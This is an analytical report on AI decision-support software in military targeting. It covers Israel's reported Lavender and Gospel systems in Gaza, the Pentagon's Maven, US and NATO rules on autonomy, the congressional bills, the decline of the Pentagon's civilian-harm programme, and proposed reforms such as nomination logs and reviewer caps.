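In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that one system, Gospel, recommended buildings to attack, and another, Lavender, rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The Belgian research institute GRIP (2025) writes that Lavender helped produce a list of 37,000 potential targets in the first weeks of the war, and that a third program, Where's Daddy, alerted officers when a listed man arrived at his family home.

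According to the officers, the army gave general approval to use Lavender's lists of junior fighters after checking a sample and finding that about 90 per cent of the people in it belonged to these groups. Some said they then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. A proper individual review of every name might have found many of them, but the officers said their superiors didn't require one.

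The reported casualty limits were also far looser than before. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said that in 2014 the military would accept one civilian death to kill a high-level militant, according to NZ Herald. Soldiers who testified to the Israeli group Breaking the Silence put the figure in the Gaza war at about 15 for a single low-level Hamas member.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said Lavender was a database that analysts used to verify targets they had already identified. In a statement quoted by Today in the Markets, it said its procedures required "an individual assessment of the anticipated military advantage and collateral damage expected" for each target. If staff followed those procedures, the Israeli system would look much like the American one as doctrine describes it.

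In December 2024 the New York Times reported on an Israeli order, issued hours after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said it had followed the law. There is therefore good evidence that the limits were raised, although the military has not accepted the critics' account of how officers applied them.

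The claim about 20 seconds is less certain. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think it was probably wrong to say that reviewers had only seconds to decide on a strike. In their view, Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They say this in a footnote without explaining which parts of the original account they reject. Nobody has published records showing how long reviewers actually took, how many names they rejected, or how many of the dead were on the list because of Lavender.

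If Kahn and colleagues are right, their finding is only partly comforting. An officer who approves a name because his orders treat a 90 per cent chance as good enough is following policy, and might do the same with a list compiled by hand. Training him to be more sceptical of computers would do little good, so his commander would have to demand more evidence.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. This argument is a serious objection to treating a completed validation form as proof that somebody exercised judgement. It does not show that Israel would have dropped many fewer bombs without the software. Shereshevsky considers whether it would have an open question, since a military determined to attack widely might strike every target its analysts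 could find by hand.

He worries more about scale than about blind trust. The law doesn't require militaries to attack every lawful target, and they have often spared some partly because they couldn't find or reach them all. In his illustration, human analysts might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 in a day. Even if every target were lawful, civilians living nearby would face far more attacks. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest stricter proportionality rules for strikes that use such software, such as a presumption that harm above a fixed number is illegal. He acknowledges that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

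### Four views of human control

Mark Roorda, a Dutch military researcher, argued in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) that the targeting process gives people control over autonomous weapons because they set the objective, validate the target, choose the means and estimate the harm before anyone launches one. If they can't predict that the weapon will act lawfully in those circumstances, they should not use it.

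His argument is persuasive for a weapon sent against a target people have already checked. It is harder to apply to nominations, because the software runs before validation and supplies some of the information the validators use.

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how air forces choose targets, argues that control is spread across the whole process. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she criticises debates that concentrate on the last person to press a button. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target may never see the target, and relies on others to have validated it and estimated the harm. In the Belgrade embassy bombing, for example, the crew could do little about a mistake that analysts had made weeks earlier.

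Her account also shows why faster nominations matter to people who never use the software. If validators start approving targets too quickly, the pilot will still trust their work as much as before. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025), a review of the debate, uses the related idea of "distributed agency", in which people and machines both shape a decision. It recommends practical training in questioning the software's output.

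Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, are more pessimistic. They argue that software now helps identify, select and nominate targets, so it can narrow people's choices well before the formal legal decision. They say cognitive bias, system errors and speed can then weaken oversight, including the duty to take precautions.

The experiments somewhat weaken Dorsey and Bo's concern about bias, at least for people who have time to look for themselves. They do not address the concerns about speed and volume, because spotting a wrong label on one aircraft does not show how a cadet would handle 100 files a day. Dorsey and Bo also draw on reports about Gaza, where some of the most important facts are still disputed.

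Other writers expect the software to improve compliance with the law. The Australian Army Research Centre summarises the optimistic view that tools for detecting and classifying objects will make armies more effective and reduce unintended civilian casualties. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis, who helped lead the study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and Andrew Ilachinski proposed using AI to look for the usual causes of mistakes, for example by alerting staff when civilians enter the target area after the last harm estimate.

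When the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew showed that algorithm aversion can also kill people, which supports the optimists. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress.

A military could buy software that finds launchers, neglect the separate software that finds civilians, and still describe the whole system as more precise.

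Ekelhof's description of how people control targeting today is the most realistic of the four. Dorsey and Bo identify the most likely way for that control to weaken, although nobody has yet measured such weakening in a US or NATO headquarters.

### Data that would separate these views

| View | What should happen if it is right | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Roorda: the process supplies control | Validated targets turn out to be wrong equally often, whoever or whatever nominated them | Investigations after strikes, sorted by the source of the nomination |
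| Ekelhof: control is spread across the process | Crews and other late-stage staff catch few errors that validation missed | The stage at which somebody caught each error |
| Dorsey and Bo: software erodes judgement | Reviewers miss more wrong nominations as volume and speed rise | Review times and rejections on quiet and busy days |
| Optimists: software improves compliance | Strikes harm fewer civilians in similar places and conditions | Comparable strikes with and without the software |

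Militaries already hold some of these records, but a controlled trial would give clearer answers. Real validation staff would review a set of target files, some of them deliberately wrong. Some staff would see the software's nomination first, while others would describe the object in writing before seeing it. The researchers could also double the workload for half of each group.

Such a trial need not be large. If a heavier workload cut the share of wrong files that staff caught from 80 to 40 per cent, about 25 wrong files in each group would normally be enough to detect the drop. Detecting a drop from 80 to 70 per cent would take about 300 in each group, and somewhat more if the same few people reviewed many of the files.

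Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states should have to show, in a way others can verify, that their use of these tools is lawful. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia as Trump Continues Record-Breaking Bombing* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command has acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia so far in 2026, but stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm last year. Anyone repeating Shabibi's comparison for these strikes would have to do so without the military's own figures.

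## What rules govern machine nominations, and who enforces them?

The duty to validate targets also covers those nominated by machines, but very few rules apply to the nominating software. The Pentagon's most detailed rules on autonomy are for weapons, and a program that only proposes targets may not count as a weapon.

| Text | Does it cover software that only nominates targets? | Status |
|---|---|---|
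| Law of war and rules of engagement | They cover the attack, whatever the source of the nomination | Law and orders |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Only if the software is part of a weapon system | Binding Pentagon policy |
| The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | Yes | Broad principles |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | Yes | Broad principles |
| US targeting manual | Unknown, because the current edition is restricted | Guidance |
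| NATO's targeting doctrine | It covers every target but has no separate procedure for software nominations | Guidance |
| House defence bill for 2027 | Yes, expressly | Not law as of mid-October 2026 |

### A directive for weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, though it may point out possible targets or rank the ones the operator has chosen.

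The Department excluded systems "that are not weapon systems" from the directive, so it doesn't apply to Maven if Maven is just software for analysts and commanders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. That definition would suit a program in which a user can find a target and order the attack on the same screen.

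Even then, Maven would probably count as semi-autonomous, because a person still selects each target. It would have to meet the directive's standards for testing, training and clear displays. But it would avoid the strictest check, in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

The directive is stricter about classes of target. An operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class or model of tank. If a US commander launches a weapon to find and attack any missile launcher in a valley, nobody has selected a particular launcher, even if "missiles" is an approved target set. The weapon therefore counts as autonomous and would normally need the senior review. Software that sends every likely launcher to an overworked reviewer doesn't need that review, because a person approves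 each target.

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it does not require a human "in the loop" for every attack.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September with no public sign of a new version, so the January 2023 text still appears to be in force.

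### Principles, strategies and doctrine

Under the five ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, its AI, including Maven, should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" AI uses methods and data sources that others can audit, and "reliable" AI has well-defined uses and has passed tests for them. But the principles set no limit on false alerts and don't specify how long a reviewer should spend on a nomination.

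NATO adopted its own principles in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the standard for human involvement as "appropriate levels of judgment and care; clear human responsibility shall apply". An officer who approves 100 names in an hour is clearly responsible for them, but whether he took appropriate care is much harder to judge, and NATO has published no test for it.

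Recent US guidance has mostly encouraged faster adoption of AI. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* (Lopez), an official news story, describes a team that Hegseth assembled for that purpose. Trump's June memo also bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). This stops a supplier from cutting off troops during an operation. It probably also means that a company that finds a dangerous fault must persuade the military to switch the model off.

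The US targeting manual, Joint Publication 3-60, has a newer edition than the public one from 2018. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, dates it 20 September 2024 and reports that the Joint Staff updated it to include lessons about civilian harm. The public can't check whether it also mentions targets nominated by software. NATO published its current targeting doctrine more than three years before it bought Maven.

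### What Congress may add

Congress could close the gap through the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compare the version the full House had passed by mid-October with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Negotiators from both chambers normally agree a final text in December or January.

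The House version expressly covers nominations. It would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI used to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." He argued that a group of planners with different expertise has built-in checks and balances, while it is almost impossible to see how software reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired general, also supports oversight but worries that restrictions will remain after the software improves.

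The Senate version sets firmer duties, but they apply less well to nominations. It covers AI used in targeting and requires "ultimate human responsibility", which includes being able to stop the system's use of force, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Maven's nominations don't use force, so there may be no use of force to stop until someone has already accepted a bad nomination. Other provisions, such as training staff to question the software and recording its failures, are more useful.

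The best compromise would combine the House's scope with the Senate's duties. The House wording alone would let the Pentagon write most of its own rules. Just Security also found that none of the proposals deals with the pace of AI-assisted campaigns or consistently requires an assessment of how a system might harm civilians.

A bill proposed by Senator Adam Schiff would require a designated commander to answer for "each engagement or class of engagements". That would make it clear whom to blame, but a commander could be accountable for a class of 500 attacks without having looked closely at any of them.

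### The civilian-harm programme

In August 2022 the Pentagon published an action plan with 133 steps for preventing, tracking and responding to civilian harm. Instruction 3000.17 made these efforts standing policy in December 2023.

Much of the plan dealt with misidentified targets. Analysts would study civilian life around a target, and "red teams" would challenge prevailing assumptions about it, sometimes as a fixed step in the targeting cycle. ProPublica reports that harm-prevention specialists were to join targeting teams. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train staff and share lessons, and a new database would record civilian harm.

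The DoD Office of Inspector General reported that most of the plan's 11 objectives were largely complete by February 2025. But commands struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not specify which offices were responsible for which steps until December 2024.

That February the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed closing or sharply reducing the center. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the programme stopped anyway. The steering committee no longer met, and the Army ended funding for the database and the red-team instructors.

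The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the center went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from a campaign that had used 13,629 munitions.

The Pentagon denies that it has abandoned the work. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the committee, replied that the programme seemed to be "gutted". The staff numbers support Smith, unless the missing staff are doing the same work elsewhere, which the Pentagon has not shown.

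In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula makes a stronger case for change. He doubts that a system built for fighting insurgents would be useful in a much larger and faster war with China. Some of the plan's procedures might well be too slow for such a war. But mistaken targets also waste weapons in a large war, and Joint Staff and command officials gave the watchdog this as one reason to keep the staff and funding.

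Software might replace some of the lost labour. The center developed an AI assistant that cut the time for civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. The center also used Maven to develop a tool that shows commanders more about the civilians in an area. These uses are promising, but the reported figure measures speed, not accuracy, and the Pentagon has stopped building the database that could show where earlier assessments went wrong.

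The remaining argument is over whether the Pentagon complies with federal law, which requires a civilian casualty policy and a working center. The Pentagon's policy chief says it does, because it has appointed a responsible official and the center still has full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also gives the official and the center specific duties. The inspector general's reading is better, but the office can only make recommendations, and both of its recommendations were unresolved when its report came out in May 2026.

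Some critics also distrust the inspector general's office. Just Security notes concerns about its independence because Trump dismissed the previous inspector general and the successor had worked with his administration. The center's former head of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash". But if the office favours the administration, its criticisms are more credible.

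### Military lawyers

Hegseth dismissed senior judge advocates in February 2025 because he did not want them to be roadblocks to the President's orders. Commanders can already overrule their lawyers, including one whose objections to every doubtful attack could otherwise paralyse a headquarters.

Other changes could leave lawyers with less time and soldiers with less training. AlterNet's *Anonymous sources claim Pentagon recklessly cutting key officials out of decisions* relays accounts of military lawyers temporarily reassigned as immigration judges and of others who heard that their job was to serve "lethality". These accounts are second-hand, so they need some caution. The Intercept (2025) reports that the Army also announced it would make law-of-war training optional.

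Hegseth has also removed layers of approval that some military leaders found slow. The Daily Herald reports that commanders nevertheless welcomed the harm-prevention specialists on their staffs. These specialists can question a nomination without sending it to Washington, so cutting both them and the approval layers removes two safeguards that could have substituted for each other.

### Questions from outside

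The congressional hearing on AI-assisted targeting that Oliverio reported took place on 16 September 2026. It was probably the hearing described on the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's page *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission heard from two human rights groups, two research institutes and a university, but not the Pentagon. It cannot pass legislation.

Human Rights Watch (2026) wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. That would prevent many of the problems with nominations, but if worded carelessly, it might also stop staff from using software that warns them about a school.

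In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians. More than 120 House Democrats had already asked what part AI played in selecting targets and making legal determinations in Iran, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026).

The DoD Office of Inspector General may be able to see more than Congress. In February 2026 it issued advice on standardising targeting terms, but the whole document is classified. In May it began evaluating how Southern Command, which carries out the boat strikes, runs its targeting cycle.

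### Which reforms would help?

Logging the source of each nomination would be the easiest reform. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press. A useful log would record the analyst or model version, the original evidence, the time of first detection and any later changes. Software could write most of it automatically. The main drawbacks would be the need for storage and security, and the risk of embarrassment. A log wouldn't prevent a bad strike by itself, but without one nobody can tell whether machine nominations are wrong more often than human ones.

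A cap on how many targets each reviewer can approve would reduce rushed reviews. If reviewers could approve at most 24 targets in a 12-hour shift, they would have half an hour for each. At the later pace of the Iran campaign, 300 to 500 targets a day, a command would need 13 to 21 reviewers daily, plus more to handle rejections. A major command could staff that. A real launcher could escape while its nomination waits in the queue, so commanders should be able to lift the cap in an emergency if they record why. Quick rejections shouldn't count towards the cap, or reviewers would have a reason to avoid them.

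Expiry dates on target data would address the apparent failure at Minab. Staff already get warnings about old images, but Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before that strike. An expired target should therefore come off the list until somebody checks it against new evidence. A command with 10,000 targets and a 90-day limit would have to recheck about 111 a day, which would take roughly five reviewers at half an hour per target. Getting new images would be the larger burden, especially where clouds or air defences get in the way. Staff might also renew the date without really checking, so they should name the new source for each renewal.

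A separate database for no-strike checks would help catch shared errors like the one in Belgrade. It has to draw on different sources, such as health ministries and aid groups, because a second copy of the Pentagon's list would contain the same mistakes. Another Just Security article proposes that targeting software recognise protected emblems, which could catch a marked clinic missing from every list. Both checks would produce false alarms, and an enemy could misuse an emblem. Staff would need time to resolve the contradictions.

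Requiring fresh approval when software changes would help address the problem of models that work in one place and fail in another. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Directive 3000.09 already requires a new senior review if an autonomous weapon's algorithms, target sets or surroundings change substantially. Applying that whole process to Maven would be too slow, since it could delay urgent corrections like those after Minab. A quicker rule would be to test each new version on the same set of difficult images, and again before using it in a new climate or on a new class of target. If a new version did worse than trained analysts, staff could keep using the old one or search by hand until engineers had fixed the problem.
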